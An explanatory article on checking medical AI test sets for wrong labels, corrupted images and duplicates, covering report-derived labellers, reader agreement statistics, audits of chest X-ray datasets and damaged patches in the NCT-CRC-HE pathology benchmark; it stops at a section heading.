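# Checking medical AI test sets by hand for wrong labels and corrupted images

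## What is a medical test set, and what counts as an error in it?

A medical test set is a collection of labeled medical images that developers keep out of an AI system's training and use only to score it. The label is the answer recorded for an image, such as "pneumothorax" for a chest X-ray or "benign" for a photograph of a mole. A benchmark is a public dataset with a fixed scoring rule that lets different teams compare their systems. Scoring means running the system on every image and counting how often its output matches the label, so a wrong label or a damaged image can change the score.

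*A Skinfold Imitating a Pneumothorax* (Alayyan, Hammad and Majeed, 2024) describes a man in his late 80s who came to hospital after a fall, with signs of pneumonia. His chest X-ray seemed to show a pneumothorax (air between the lung and the chest wall) on the left side. A CT scan, which shows the chest in cross-section, found no such air. A fold of skin had caused the suspicious line on the X-ray. If the hospital had contributed this X-ray to a benchmark with the label "pneumothorax", copied from the first reading, a system that correctly answered "no pneumothorax" would be marked wrong.

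### From images to a score

Developers usually divide a dataset into three parts that do not overlap. They fit the system to the training set by adjusting its internal settings until its outputs come close to the labels, compare versions of it on the validation set, and score the finished version on the test set. In *AAPM Task Group Report 273*, a set of recommendations from the American Association of Physicists in Medicine, Hadjiiski, Cha and colleagues advise using any given test set only once, because developers who see a poor result, change the system and try again are gradually fitting it to the test. They admit that researchers find using a test set only once psychologically difficult. Developers cannot choose how often to test on half of the 200 chest X-rays described in *RSNA Large Language Model Benchmark Dataset for Chest Radiographs of Cardiothoracic Disease* (Wei, Flanders and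 colleagues, 2026), because the Radiological Society of North America published 100 and keeps the other 100 for its own evaluations.

Test sets are often far smaller than training sets because good labels take expert time. CheXpert, a widely used chest X-ray dataset, has 224,316 X-rays with labels that software extracted from written reports. Its test set has 500 examinations, which radiologists labelled by looking at the images (*VisualCheXbert*, 2021).

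The usual scores come from a table of four counts. The numbers below are invented, for a test set of 200 chest X-rays.

| | Label: pneumothorax | Label: no pneumothorax |
|---|---|---|
| System's output: pneumothorax | 32 | 16 |
| System's output: no pneumothorax | 8 | 144 |
| Total | 40 | 160 |

Sensitivity is the share of diseased cases that the system calls positive, here 32 of 40, or 80%. Specificity is the share of healthy cases that it calls negative, 144 of 160, or 90%. Prevalence is the share of cases that have the disease, 40 of 200, or 20%. Prevalence affects how often a positive output is right. In the table, 32 of the 48 positive outputs are right, about two thirds. If only 40 patients in 2,000 had a pneumothorax, a system with the same sensitivity and specificity would produce 196 false alarms and 32 correct positives, so only 14% of its positive outputs would be right.

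Most systems produce a number for each image, and developers choose the threshold above which the number counts as "pneumothorax". AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) does not depend on that threshold. It is the chance that the system gives a randomly chosen positive case a higher number than a randomly chosen negative one. The table's 40 positives and 160 negatives form 6,400 pairs; if the positive case has the higher number in 5,760 of them, the AUROC is 0.90. Random guessing gives 0.5, and ranking every positive above every negative gives 1. A change in prevalence alone does not change the AUROC. For this reason, *Rethinking Clinical Relevance in Chest X-ray Machine Learning* (Fytas, Selby and colleagues, 2026) uses it to compare systems across label sets with very different shares of positives.

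### Where the label comes from

All of these figures are calculated as if the labels were correct. The procedure that produces a label is called the reference standard, and how uncertain the label is depends on that procedure. Many papers call the label "ground truth", but Tejani, Klontzas and Gatti (2024), in *Checklist for Artificial Intelligence in Medical Imaging (CLAIM)*, ask researchers to drop that phrase because it implies an absolute truth when a medical label may be uncertain.

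The strongest common standard for a suspected tumour is a biopsy, in which a pathologist examines a piece of the tissue. A pneumothorax leaves no tissue to biopsy, so CT serves as the standard instead. *Diagnostic accuracy of a commercially available deep-learning algorithm in supine chest radiographs* compared the software's output and the radiologists' X-ray reports with each trauma patient's CT report. Doctors order biopsies and CT scans for patients they are already worried about, so a test set that includes only confirmed cases leaves out much of ordinary practice. Strong standards are also not universal. *Systematic review of research design and reporting of imaging studies*, which covered 186 cancer-imaging studies, found that half used tissue examination, follow-up or definitive imaging, and that five gave a reason for their choice of standard.

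Follow-up means waiting to see what happens to the patient. It takes little work where records are good, but the length of the wait can change the score greatly. *Simulating mismatch between calibration and target population in AI for mammography* reports that radiologists' sensitivity, at a specificity of 93%, was 93% when the researchers counted cancers diagnosed within 12 months of the mammogram, 73% at 24 months, 54% at 36 and 33% at 48. Sensitivity fell because a longer wait adds cancers that were tiny or absent on the day of the mammogram, and all of these count as misses. A short wait biases sensitivity upward, since many of the cancers diagnosed in the first year are found because the radiologists flagged them.

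When no further test exists, a panel of readers usually decides the correct label. Hadjiiski and colleagues would ideally have more than two experts, so that an outlier can be spotted. But readers who see only the X-ray can all miss what it doesn't show. In *Association of Chest Anteroposterior Radiography with Computed Tomography*, a study of blunt chest injuries, 686 of 1,284 cases (53%) had a pneumothorax that was visible on CT but not on the X-ray. A panel reading only the X-rays could have agreed on the wrong label for all 686. Some studies therefore give the panel more information. In *Evaluation of the clinical performance of an AI-based application*, the two radiologists who set the reference standard also consulted earlier and later X-rays and CT scans.

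The easiest source of labels to obtain is the report that a radiologist wrote at the time, because it already exists for every patient. Hadjiiski and colleagues advise against using it, since doctors write reports for patient care and their conclusions are often nuanced. Fytas and colleagues measured how much labels from reports differ from labels from images. Two consultant radiologists labelled 650 chest X-rays from Cambridge University Hospitals without seeing the reports or the patients' histories, and a senior colleague settled their disagreements. The same two then labelled the 650 reports without seeing the images. Across 12 findings, 469 of the 794 positive labels from the images (59%) were negative in the reports, and 245 of the 618 positive labels from the reports (40%) were negative in the images. The senior radiologist attributed many of the mismatches to the missing history.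 A doctor who knows that the patient has a fever can call a white patch "consolidation", meaning that something has filled the air spaces, while a reader without that knowledge may only call it "lung opacity". A mismatch alone is therefore not enough to call either label an error.

For the man with the skin fold, software reading the first report would probably have produced the label "pneumothorax". Members of a panel might have disagreed with each other, but CT gave a definite answer.

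### Measuring agreement between readers

Where a label rests on people's judgement, the natural check is whether independent readers give the same one. Raw agreement flatters them, because two readers who both answer "no" most of the time will often agree by luck. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Here p_o is the share of cases on which the two readers agree, and p_e is the share on which they would agree by chance, given how often each says yes. Suppose two radiologists read the same 200 X-rays for pneumothorax. Both say yes to 30 and both say no to 140, so they agree on 170 and p_o is 0.85. The first alone says yes to another 10 and the second alone to another 20, so the first says yes to 40 in total (20%) and the second to 50 (25%). By chance, they would both say yes to 0.20 × 0.25 = 5% of the X-rays and both say no to 0.80 × 0.75 = 60%, so p_e is 0.65. Kappa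 is then (0.85 − 0.65) / (1 − 0.65), or 0.57, which is usually called "moderate" agreement. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means the readers agree only as often as expected by chance.

*Some common statistical methods for assessing rater agreement in radiological studies* stresses that kappa is highly sensitive to prevalence. If each radiologist had said yes to only 10% of the X-rays, the same 85% agreement would have given a kappa of 0.17. The review concludes that kappa values from different studies are not reliably comparable. It also notes that Cohen's kappa works for only two readers; Krippendorff's alpha, which is based on the amount of disagreement, works for any number of readers and can handle cases that some of them skipped.

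Kappa varies widely from one finding to the next. Between the two Cambridge radiologists, kappa for the images ran from 0.15 for atelectasis (partial collapse of a lung) to 0.67 for pleural effusion (fluid around the lung), in a version of the statistic that penalises "positive" against "negative" more heavily than "positive" against "uncertain". They agreed more on the reports, with kappa from 0.80 to 0.94, but a report and its image can still point to different labels. Consolidation had the highest kappa for reports, yet it was the finding on which report labels and image labels agreed least, at about 0.22. In the radiological society's benchmark, Wei and colleagues found 0.81 for hiatal hernia and 0.48 for airspace opacity, but they compared each radiologist with a majority vote that included the radiologist's own, which raises the figure.

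### Four faults, and two hard boundaries

A label error is a label that contradicts the best available evidence about the case. The label "pneumothorax" on the skin-fold X-ray is an error once the CT shows no pneumothorax. Label noise is the wider term for all the differences between a dataset's labels and the truth.

A corrupted image is one whose content was damaged in scanning, processing, compression or file handling, such as an X-ray missing its lower third after a broken transfer. An off-topic image is one that does not belong in the dataset, such as a knee X-ray among chest X-rays. Gröger, Lionetti and colleagues (2023), in *Intrinsic Self-Supervision for Data Quality Audits*, also count device malfunctions as off-topic. Separating corrupted images from off-topic ones is more useful for repairing a test set, because the hospital's archive may still have a sound copy of a corrupted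 X-ray, whereas the knee X-ray has to be removed. They also warn that an unusual image is not off-topic if the dataset's makers included it on purpose.

Near duplicates are two or more images that show the same thing with slight changes, such as an X-ray and a copy of it with higher contrast. Two X-rays of one patient taken on successive days are harder to classify, because the second adds new information if the lung has changed overnight.

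The boundary between a label error and an ambiguous case is more disputed. An ambiguous case is one on which competent experts, given the same information, reasonably disagree. For example, a skin fold on a chest X-ray can look like a pneumothorax. According to *Thoracic abnormal air collections in patients in the intensive care unit*, a fold appears as a broad band that may extend beyond the chest cavity, with blood vessels still visible past it, whereas a pneumothorax shows the edge of the lung itself, normally with no vessels beyond. But *Pneumothorax or Skin Fold?* describes a case in which the absence of vessels was of limited help, and notes that a second X-ray or an ultrasound does not always resolve the doubt.

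If a patient with such an X-ray never had a CT, one radiologist may say pneumothorax and another skin fold, and neither label is an error. The X-ray may be as hard to read as that of the man in his late 80s, but he had a CT, and better evidence can resolve an ambiguous case. An audit needs a rule for cases where no such evidence turns up. In *CleanPatrick*, Gröger, Lionetti and colleagues (2025) audited a public collection of skin photographs. They asked annotators "is the label of this picture clearly wrong?" and counted only a yes as an error. This strict wording keeps differences of opinion from being counted as mistakes, but it misses some real errors.

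There is similarly no sharp line between corrupted images and poor ones, and much of medicine relies on poor images. When a patient is too ill to stand, a radiographer slides the X-ray plate behind them in bed, and the image may be crooked, pale or crossed by skin folds. Doctors have to read such images anyway, and software meant for that ward will have to as well.

A chest X-ray can look washed out because radiation scattered in a large patient imaged at the bedside, or because software clumsily squeezed the thousands of grey levels in the original file into 256. Nobody may be able to tell the two apart on the screen. The sensible test for an error is whether the doctor at the time saw the same picture, and checking that requires the original file in DICOM, the standard format for medical images. Wei and colleagues complain that existing datasets mostly offer reduced JPEG or PNG copies,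 which leaves a reviewer with no original to compare.

Handling images that are poor in quality but not corrupted is a separate choice. *Evaluation of the clinical performance of an AI-based application* rated each X-ray's quality from 1 to 5 and noted the reason for any defect. Fytas and colleagues excluded images too poor for diagnosis. Exclusion is defensible, but the score then applies only to readable X-rays.

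### Why the same fault does more harm in test data

A system can learn well from imperfect labels. Each training image slightly adjusts the system's settings, and if the wrong labels are scattered at random, their effects largely cancel out. Hadjiiski and colleagues note that a large training set with noisy labels may do as well as a small clean one, though the system handles new cases less well as the share of noisy labels grows. Wei, Deng and colleagues (2024), in *Deep learning with noisy labels in medical prediction problems*, reviewed 60 papers and found that most of the studies on this point reported substantial harm to performance, while some described such systems as resilient. Errors that all push the system in the same direction do not cancel out. If every skin fold in the training set is labelled "pneumothorax", the system learns that skin folds are pneumothoraces.

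Label errors do not cancel in this way in a test set, because the scoring rule treats every label as correct. If the skin-fold X-ray is one of the eight apparent misses in the table above, correcting its label means the system has found 32 of 39 pneumothoraces instead of 32 of 40, which raises its sensitivity from 80% to 82%. Adding more X-rays with equally unreliable labels would make the figure more stable but no closer to the true value.

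Off-topic and corrupted images raise or lower the score for reasons that have little to do with reading chest X-rays. Near duplicates count one patient twice, and when one copy is in the training set, the system gets credit for an image it was in effect trained on. Hadjiiski and colleagues accept weak labels in some training but, for these reasons, call strong labels essential for the test set.

Errors are most harmful when the training and test data share them. If the labels in both came from hurried first readings that mistook skin folds for pneumothoraces, a system that learned the same mistake would be marked correct on those X-rays, and a more accurate system would score lower.

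## How do wrong labels get into medical test sets?

CheXpert and several other large chest X-ray collections rely mainly on labels that software extracted from radiologists' reports. The others include ChestX-ray14, from the clinical centre of the US National Institutes of Health; MIMIC-CXR, from a hospital in Boston; and PadChest, from a hospital in Spain. Anyone who holds back part of such a collection as a test set, without relabelling it, scores systems against the software's output.

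### One sentence through a rule-based labeller

Doctors ordered a chest X-ray for a patient with a fever to look for pneumonia. The radiologist found "no focal consolidation to suggest pneumonia", but the X-ray is labelled "pneumonia" in MIMIC-CXR. Rafferty and Rajan reprint this report as an example of a false positive in *Limitations of Public Chest Radiography Datasets for Artificial Intelligence* (2025). The label came from CheXpert's labelling program, which works in three stages (Irvin, Rajpurkar et al., *CheXpert*, 2019).

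The program first searches the report's impression (the radiologist's short summary) for phrases on a long list that radiologists compiled by hand. It should find two in this sentence, "consolidation" and "pneumonia".

It then parses the grammar of the sentence and checks each phrase against three sets of rules, in this order: expressions of doubt that contain a negative word, plain negations, and other expressions of doubt, such as "may represent". The order matters for a phrase like "cannot exclude pneumothorax". Because "exclude" normally means that a finding is absent, a program that tried the negation rules first would mark the pneumothorax as absent, although the radiologist had left it open. Any phrase that matches no rule counts as positive. In the lymphoma patient's report, "no" modifies "consolidation", and "pneumonia" is one grammatical step further away, linked through "to suggest".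 Presumably no negation rule covered that link, so the program marked pneumonia as positive by default.

The last stage combines the phrases into one label per finding. The program labels a finding positive if any mention of it is positive, uncertain if no mention is positive but at least one is uncertain, and negative if every mention is negated. If it finds no mention, it leaves the label blank.

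The program is weak on pneumonia. Irvin and colleagues had two radiologists annotate 1,000 reports and compared the program's output with theirs. They used the F1 score, which combines the share of the program's calls that are right with the share of true cases it finds (1 is perfect). At recognizing when a report rules out a finding, the program scored 0.98 for pneumothorax and 0.75 for pneumonia. Recognizing uncertainty was harder, with an average score of 0.77 across findings. *Hesitation is defeat?* (2025) points out that rule-based labellers catch doubt only when the radiologist words it openly, as in "possibly", and cannot tell one kind of doubt from another. Irvin and colleagues found a related problem with the common phrase "atelectasis versus consolidation". Their program marks both findings uncertain, but radiologists who looked at the images often settled on atelectasis and ruled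 out consolidation.

### Findings that nobody wrote down

Suppose a patient has the same fluid around the lung today as yesterday. The radiologist, writing for a doctor who already knows about the fluid, may put only "No interval change". The labeling program finds no phrase from its list and leaves every disease blank. It gives the label "No Finding" to any report with no positive or uncertain disease, so an X-ray with a visible effusion is grouped with the normal ones. Jang, Kim and colleagues (2020), in *Assessment of the Robustness of Convolutional Neural Networks in Labeling Noise*, suggest this as one source of error in public datasets, though they did not count how often it happens. The program also marks "Heart size is stable" as uncertain, because radiologists write it about both enlarged and normal hearts.

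Even longer reports leave some findings unmentioned, and researchers usually convert these blanks to negatives, as *VisualCheXbert* notes. *Caveats in Generating Medical Imaging Labels from Radiology Reports* (Olatunji, Yao and colleagues, 2019) compared labels for 1,000 chest X-rays from two groups of radiologists, one reading the images and the other reading the reports. The group reading the images found a medical device or foreign body on 186 X-rays, but the labels from the reports included only 43% of these. The first group also found an enlarged heart on 121 X-rays, of which the report labels included 11%. In most of the disagreements, the radiologist who wrote the report had covered only what mattered to the doctor who ordered the X-ray, and had left out old, unchanged or age-related findings. This is sensible in a report, but it produces false negatives when researchers turn the report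 into labels.

Consolidation showed the opposite pattern, with 257 cases from the reports and 143 from the images, perhaps because the radiologists who wrote the reports knew the patients' histories.

Labels can also depend on which section of the report they are taken from. Many reports have a findings section, which describes the image, and an impression, which interprets it. When Fytas and colleagues had radiologists label the two sections of the same MIMIC-CXR reports separately, the average kappa between the two sets of labels was only 0.31 over four findings. According to *MIMIC-CXR-JPG, a large publicly available database of labeled chest radiographs* (2019), 83% of the dataset's reports have an impression, and most of the rest have only a findings section or something equivalent. Labels within one dataset can therefore come from different sections.

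### Oakden-Rayner's audit of ChestX-ray14 and MURA

Luke Oakden-Rayner, a radiologist in Adelaide, published an early and much-cited demonstration of these faults in *Exploring large scale public medical image datasets* (2019). He thought the basic problem was that the people who use a public dataset did not make it and usually cannot read the images. He took about 700 X-rays from ChestX-ray14, 50 for each label, and checked whether he could see the finding named in the label. This gave him each label's positive predictive value, which is the share of images with that label that show the finding.

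He judged the labels by two standards. Under the permissive one, he accepted a label if the image could plausibly fit it. The other was closer to what a radiologist would report in practice. The last column of the table gives the values from the dataset's documentation.

| Label | Permissive standard | Clinical standard | Documentation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enlarged heart | 70% | 52% | 100% |
| Atelectasis | 80% | 50% | 99% |
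| Nodule | 76% | 64% | 96% |
| Pleural effusion | 74% | 70% | 93% |
| Mass | 64% | 46% | 75% |
| Normal | 76% | 62% | 87% |
| Infiltration | 66% | 36% | 74% |
| Pneumonia | 60% | 50% | 66% |
| Pneumothorax | 90% | 90% | 90% |
| Emphysema | 14% | 10% | not given |

Even under the permissive standard, most values are 10 to 30 points below the documented ones. The dataset's makers tested their text-mining program on a different collection, OpenI, which people had labelled by hand from the reports. Their figures therefore measure how well the program extracted what radiologists wrote, whereas Oakden-Rayner's measure how well the labels describe the images.

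In 86% of the "emphysema" cases, the X-ray showed subcutaneous emphysema, which is air under the skin, and not the lung disease, because the program had matched the word without distinguishing its meanings. The pneumothorax label was correct 90% of the time, but 80% of the cases had a chest drain, the tube that treats a pneumothorax, and often no other sign of one. Among cases without a drain, the label was correct only 60% of the time. That figure is rough, since it comes from about ten X-rays if the 50 images had the same mix. A system trained and tested on such labels could score well by recognising drains, and would then be of little use for finding a pneumothorax that nobody has noticed yet.

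He checked each image only for the label it already had, so he could not measure how many findings the labels missed. He did notice many unlabelled hernias, although 94% of the hernia labels he checked were correct.

The second dataset, MURA, contains 40,561 X-ray images of the shoulder, arm and hand from Stanford. The hospital's radiologists marked each study "normal" or "abnormal" as they wrote their reports, so the labels did not come from text. Oakden-Rayner relabelled 714 randomly chosen studies without seeing the original labels. Compared with his labels, the MURA labels had a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 75%. The MURA labels marked 92% of the studies with fractures as abnormal. For degenerative joint disease (the wear that comes with age), sensitivity was 60% and specificity 82%.

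The Stanford team that made MURA said privately that many of the radiologists had taken "normal" to mean "normal for age". That would explain why studies showing joint disease were labeled normal, but it can't be tested because the dataset doesn't include patients' ages. The team had reviewed 100 abnormal studies and found degenerative disease in 35, which suggested that the abnormal label covered it. If they had also reviewed normal studies, they would probably have found the cases labeled normal.

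### Reader mistakes, and the limits of one reader

Oakden-Rayner treated his own reading as the truth when he calculated his figures, and he acknowledged its weaknesses. He worked from copies with about 255 grey levels, while the original files had 3,000 or more. In many ChestX-ray14 images the heart was uniformly white, so he could not see anything behind it. He had no patient histories. When he rechecked the shoulder X-rays that he had called normal and Stanford's radiologists had called abnormal, he found that he had missed several subtle fractures and two bone lesions. Most of the others still looked normal to him. Small samples add further uncertainty. With 50 images, a value of 70% is compatible with anything from about 56% to 81%.

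Even a single reader may label the same image differently on a second reading. Jang and colleagues had one chest radiologist with more than 20 years' experience sort 200 images from ChestX-ray14 into normal and abnormal, twice, and the two readings differed on 16 images. For 200 CheXpert images, they report that the two readings matched on only 56%, which cannot be correct given their other figures. The radiologist agreed with the dataset's labels on 162 images in the first reading and 154 in the second. Because each image could only be called normal or abnormal, the two readings must have matched on at least 116 images, or 58%. Jang and colleagues blame blurry images for the low repeatability on CheXpert, but the true figure is unclear.

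More readers help, but several readers can make the same mistake. Irvin and colleagues show an X-ray that a board-certified radiologist interpreted as pulmonary oedema (fluid in the lungs) caused by heart trouble. Two other radiologists had marked oedema as absent or unlikely. On a panel of three, those two would have outvoted a correct third reader, and the label would have been wrong.

Rafferty and Rajan had two radiologists each check the labels on 120 images from MIMIC-CXR and 120 from CheXpert, with 20 images per dataset for each of six labels. One radiologist agreed with 52% of the MIMIC-CXR labels and the other with 59%. For CheXpert, the figures were 49% and 50%. The sample included as many images for rare and difficult labels as for common ones, so these percentages are not error rates for the datasets as a whole. The radiologists disagreed with each other on about a fifth of the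 images, mostly because one accepted the label and the other did not see the finding or could not tell whether it was there.

The two researchers then compared the disputed cases with the reports. The report supported the radiologist against the label in 64 of 70 cases in CheXpert and in 61 of about 71 in MIMIC-CXR (the published counts do not quite add up). They conclude that the extraction program is a major source of error, whereas Oakden-Rayner mostly blamed incomplete reports. The studies' designs explain part of the difference. Five of the six labels in the 2025 audit were diseases, so it mostly looked for findings that the labels had wrongly added, which is the kind of error that misread negations produce. Omissions from reports cause errors among the negatives, which the audit barely sampled. Still, its results are hard to reconcile with the 1,000-report test, because the same program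 handled mentions of pneumothorax almost perfectly there, while the two radiologists accepted only 20% and 40% of the pneumothorax labels in CheXpert. The audit's twenty images per label are too few to settle the matter.

### Labels from language models

Language models do not need hand-written rules and cope better with unusual wording, but they can repeat the mistakes of the rule-based labellers they learn from. *Hesitation is defeat?* reports that CheXpert++, an early language-model labeller trained on the output of CheXpert's rules, matched that output about 99.8% of the time. With agreement that close, it would repeat nearly all of CheXpert's errors. *CheXbert* (2020) reports that CheXpert++ improved after a little further training on sentences that experts had labelled.

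A newer and much larger test used CT-RATE, a public collection of chest CT scans with reports and labels for 18 abnormalities. *Large Language Model–Assisted Cleaning of Report-Derived Labels* (Yamagishi, Takamatsu and colleagues, June 2026) used OpenAI's GPT-5.4 to label 24,434 of the reports. Of the 439,812 individual labels, 96.4% matched the existing ones. Agreement was above 92% for every abnormality except lymphadenopathy (enlarged lymph nodes), where it was 79.4%, with a kappa of only 0.31.

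To find out which labels were right, a radiology fellow annotated 100 randomly chosen reports for all 18 abnormalities, and a board-certified radiologist reviewed the work, giving 1,800 reference labels. CT-RATE's original labels matched 97.6% of them (about 43 errors). GPT-5.4 matched 98.4%, and a majority vote of GPT-5.4 and two other models matched 98.6% (about 25 errors). The margins of error overlap, so this sample does not firmly establish that the models are more accurate.

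The same readers also reviewed cases where GPT-5.4 and CT-RATE disagreed, in two separate sets of 100:

| Disagreements reviewed | GPT-5.4 right | CT-RATE right | Both acceptable |
|---|---|---|---|
| All abnormalities except lymphadenopathy | 72 | 25 | 3 |
| Lymphadenopathy | 91 | 8 | 1 |

For findings other than lymphadenopathy, replacing every disputed label with the model's answer would have introduced one new error for about every three it fixed. For lymphadenopathy, the model was nearly always right. It disagreed with the existing label on about 5,000 reports, so if the sample is typical, more than 4,000 of CT-RATE's lymphadenopathy labels contradict the report. Some of the wrong positive labels came from reports that mentioned only small, apparently normal lymph nodes. Others involved negations or the abbreviation "LAP".

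Nobody in this study looked at a scan. A label counted as correct if it matched the report, so the audit could not detect three kinds of error. If the radiologist missed an enlarged node, the report does not mention it, and the label "absent" counts as correct. The same happens if the radiologist saw the node but thought it not worth mentioning, because Yamagishi and colleagues had told GPT-5.4 to mark unmentioned findings as absent. If the radiologist mistook a blood vessel for a node, a label that repeats the mistake also counts as correct. The 97.6% therefore measures how often the labels match the reports. Their accuracy as descriptions of the scans could be a good deal lower, as it was for ChestX-ray14. *Forensic Reproducibility Audit of a Radiology Vision-Language Model Benchmark* (2026) makes the same distinction for AI-written reports. Software extracted labels from both the AI's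 text and the radiologist's, and the paper calls a mismatch "automated report-label discordance" rather than "hallucination" because nobody had checked the image.

A language model can also affect a test set before any radiologist reviews it. For the Radiological Society of North America's benchmark, Wei and colleagues used Phi-4-Reasoning to label 13,735 chest X-ray studies from their reports, then selected 1,000 that the model had labeled with at least one of 12 findings for the next steps. Radiologists could later correct a wrong label, but a study was never sent to them if the model had missed its only finding.

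### Labels copied from atlas captions

Skin photographs usually have no report. Many come from online atlases that doctors use for teaching, and a dataset's makers can collect thousands of them by using the captions as labels. *CleanPatrick*, by Gröger and colleagues, audited Fitzpatrick17k, a collection of nearly 17,000 photographs, including duplicates, from two such atlases. An atlas caption gives the disease that the patient had, but the photograph may show a healing patch, a complication or a part of the body where the disease is hard to see. A student can use the atlas's text and neighbouring pictures to interpret the photograph, but a test set keeps only the picture and the disease name. The dataset's makers also have no medical record to check, so if an atlas editor filed a photograph under the wrong disease, they record that disease as the correct answer.

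### The same word for different things

Some labels are wrong only because two datasets use a term differently. ChestX-ray14 has separate labels for pneumonia, consolidation and infiltration, but Oakden-Rayner found no pattern that explained why an image had one and not another, and thought the differences were mostly arbitrary. MIMIC-CXR uses CheXpert's categories, which differ from those of ChestX-ray14. Researchers who want to test one system on several datasets have to match the labels of one to those of another, and the labelling schemes often overlap little.

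Renaming a label can make a correct label wrong. On a consultant radiologist's advice, Rafferty and Rajan changed CheXpert's "Lung Lesion" to "Lung Cancer". Their two reviewers then accepted only 15% to 40% of the lung cancer labels, which the researchers blamed on text mining. The new name may be partly responsible, because a lung lesion can be benign, and a radiologist who would accept "lesion" may well reject "cancer".

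"No finding" also varies in meaning between datasets, because it means only that none of the dataset's own categories applies. Jang and colleagues point out that an X-ray with a cavity from tuberculosis could qualify in ChestX-ray14 or CheXpert, since neither has a category for it. Datasets also treat uncertain findings differently, so the same answer to the same X-ray could be scored as right, scored as wrong or left unscored. For a report that says "possible consolidation", the CT-RATE audit instructed GPT-5.4 to give a positive label, CheXpert's program labels the finding uncertain, and Fytas and colleagues leave uncertain labels out of the scoring.

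### Which chest X-ray benchmarks have labels from radiologists

Several of the well-known benchmarks now have test labels from people who looked at the images. Others still depend on reports.

| Benchmark | Source of the test labels |
|---|---|
| CheXpert | Majority vote of five radiologists, 500 studies |
| VinDr-CXR | Radiologists, from the images |
| RSNA Pneumonia | Radiologists, from the images |
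| CXR-LT 2026 | Radiologists, in most cases starting from findings in the report |
| RSNA chest X-ray benchmark of 2026 | Language model, then radiologists |
| ChestX-ray14 | Software, from reports; separate radiologist labels for some test images |
| MIMIC-CXR | Software, from reports; expert labels for a small part |
| PadChest | Software, from reports, with 27% reviewed by hand |
| BRAX (Brazil) | Software, from reports |

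Test scores on CheXpert's 500 studies are free of label-extraction errors, though individual radiologists did not always agree with the majority. For ChestX-ray14, Google's researchers produced new labels for a subset of the test images, and according to the RSNA, three board-certified radiologists decided each label. A system's score on ChestX-ray14 can therefore be based on either the original or the new labels, and readers need to check which. Google Cloud's documentation describes the new labels, but Fytas and colleagues write that image labels for the dataset are no longer public.

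MIMIC-CXR is the largest of these collections, with 377,110 X-rays. A dataset description on PhysioNet, the repository that hosts it, lists the small number of radiologist-verified labels as a major limitation. Some of the existing expert labels are based on report text, which Fytas and colleagues found does not always match the reports in the current release. Two of their radiologists have since labelled 735 of the X-rays by looking at the images, with no third radiologist to settle disagreements.

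The CXR-LT challenge, a competition on rare chest findings, took its labels from radiology reports in 2023 and 2024. The 2026 edition, described in *CXR-LT 2026 Challenge* (Dong, Lin and colleagues, 2026), used labels that radiologists had reviewed. Its main test set has 1,400 X-rays from a part of PadChest where software had extracted the positive findings from the reports. Two radiologists then independently checked each finding against the image. This should catch a negation that the software misread, but it is less likely to catch a finding that the first radiologist never wrote down, because the reviewers started from what was in the report. For a second, smaller test set, two radiologists labelled 159 X-rays from the National Institutes of Health directly from the images. In 30 cases they agreed that one of the six rare findings was present. They disagreed on 53, and a third, more experienced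 radiologist confirmed a finding in 49 of those.

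## How do corrupted, irrelevant and repeated images get in?

An image can spoil a test set even when its label is right. Software carries out most of the steps between the scanner and the benchmark file without anyone looking at the result.

### From the scanner to the file

Some faults arise while the hospital is making the image. For a pathology slide, a technician cuts a thin slice of tissue, stains it and mounts it on glass, and a scanner photographs it. The tool *HistoART* (2025) checks these scans for air bubbles, out-of-focus areas, blood, folded tissue, damaged tissue and marker ink. An X-ray can miss the edge of a lung because the patient was off-centre.

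The file also carries tags that record details such as the body part and the direction of the X-ray beam. Staff enter many of these by hand. If a knee X-ray is tagged "chest", a researcher who searches the archive for chest X-rays will collect it too.

Researchers then convert the files to a common format such as JPEG or PNG, and the software has to fit thousands of grey levels into 256. A poorly chosen range of grey levels may be why the heart was solid white in many of the ChestX-ray14 images that Oakden-Rayner read. Laboratories use different stains and scanners, so software often shifts the colours of pathology images towards a common appearance, a step called colour normalisation. The researchers may also compress the images, cut them into small squares called patches and resize them. Finally, they divide the collection into training and test sets, and images of one patient can end up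 in both. Some researchers download photographs from websites instead of collecting them from a hospital, and irrelevant images can get in that way.

Colour normalisation is meant to remove differences that have nothing to do with disease, but it can add some of its own. Jabar, Torkpour and colleagues (2026), in *A Multi-Criteria Evaluation of Color Normalization Methods in Histopathology*, painted parts of tissue images near-white and ran 11 normalisation methods on them. Four methods left the white areas almost untouched. Two tinted them completely, and three that use neural networks to redraw the image also added texture where there was no tissue. Several methods calculate their settings from the whole image, so a fold or blur in one part could change the colours of healthy tissue elsewhere. Jabar and colleagues therefore advise removing such faults before normalising. The choice of method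 made almost no difference to a system for detecting cell nuclei, which scored 0.33 or 0.34 on average, on a scale from 0 to 1, with all 11.

### Damaged patches in NCT-CRC-HE

NCT-CRC-HE is a popular benchmark for sorting patches of bowel tissue into nine classes. It has 100,000 training patches from 86 slides and 7,180 test patches from 50 other patients. Its makers normalised the colours with the Macenko method, one of the four that left white areas unchanged in the test by Jabar and colleagues.

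Ignatov and Malivenko (2024), in *NCT-CRC-HE*, became suspicious of the dataset because published results on it were inconsistent and their own systems learned oddly. They looked at the patches and found three problems.

Most of the "background" patches, which should show nearly empty glass, were pixelated beyond recognition. Ignatov and Malivenko blame a mishandled brightness range combined with extreme compression. The good result for the Macenko method in the other study does not rule out this explanation, because the white areas there were in images that also contained tissue. A blank patch has hardly any stain for calculating the method's settings.

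Almost half of the "debris" patches (dead cells and other remains) in the test set had a strong blue tint and an artificial-looking texture. Ignatov and Malivenko hypothesise that this happened when the colours were normalised with the Macenko method, which estimates how much of each of two stains a pixel contains, rescales both amounts to match a reference image and calculates new colours from them. An ordinary image file stores the red, green and blue of each pixel as whole numbers from 0 to 255, and the new colours can fall outside that range. If two neighbouring pixels have blue values of 215 and 250, and normalisation raises both by a fifth, to 258 and 300, both are clipped to 255 and the difference between them disappears. When this happens to thousands of pixels, the image loses the texture of the tissue. Their evidence is that a very large number of pixels in the debris test images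 have a blue value of exactly 255.

The third problem was JPEG compression. The dataset's files are in TIFF format, which can keep every detail, but the patches had earlier been saved as JPEGs. JPEG saves space by discarding fine detail block by block, and strong compression leaves a visible checkerboard. Ignatov and Malivenko estimate a JPEG quality of 30 to 60% for many patches of fat and background, and above 70% for debris and normal bowel lining. A neural network can easily detect these blocks, so it could use them to help predict the class.

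### High scores without looking at cells

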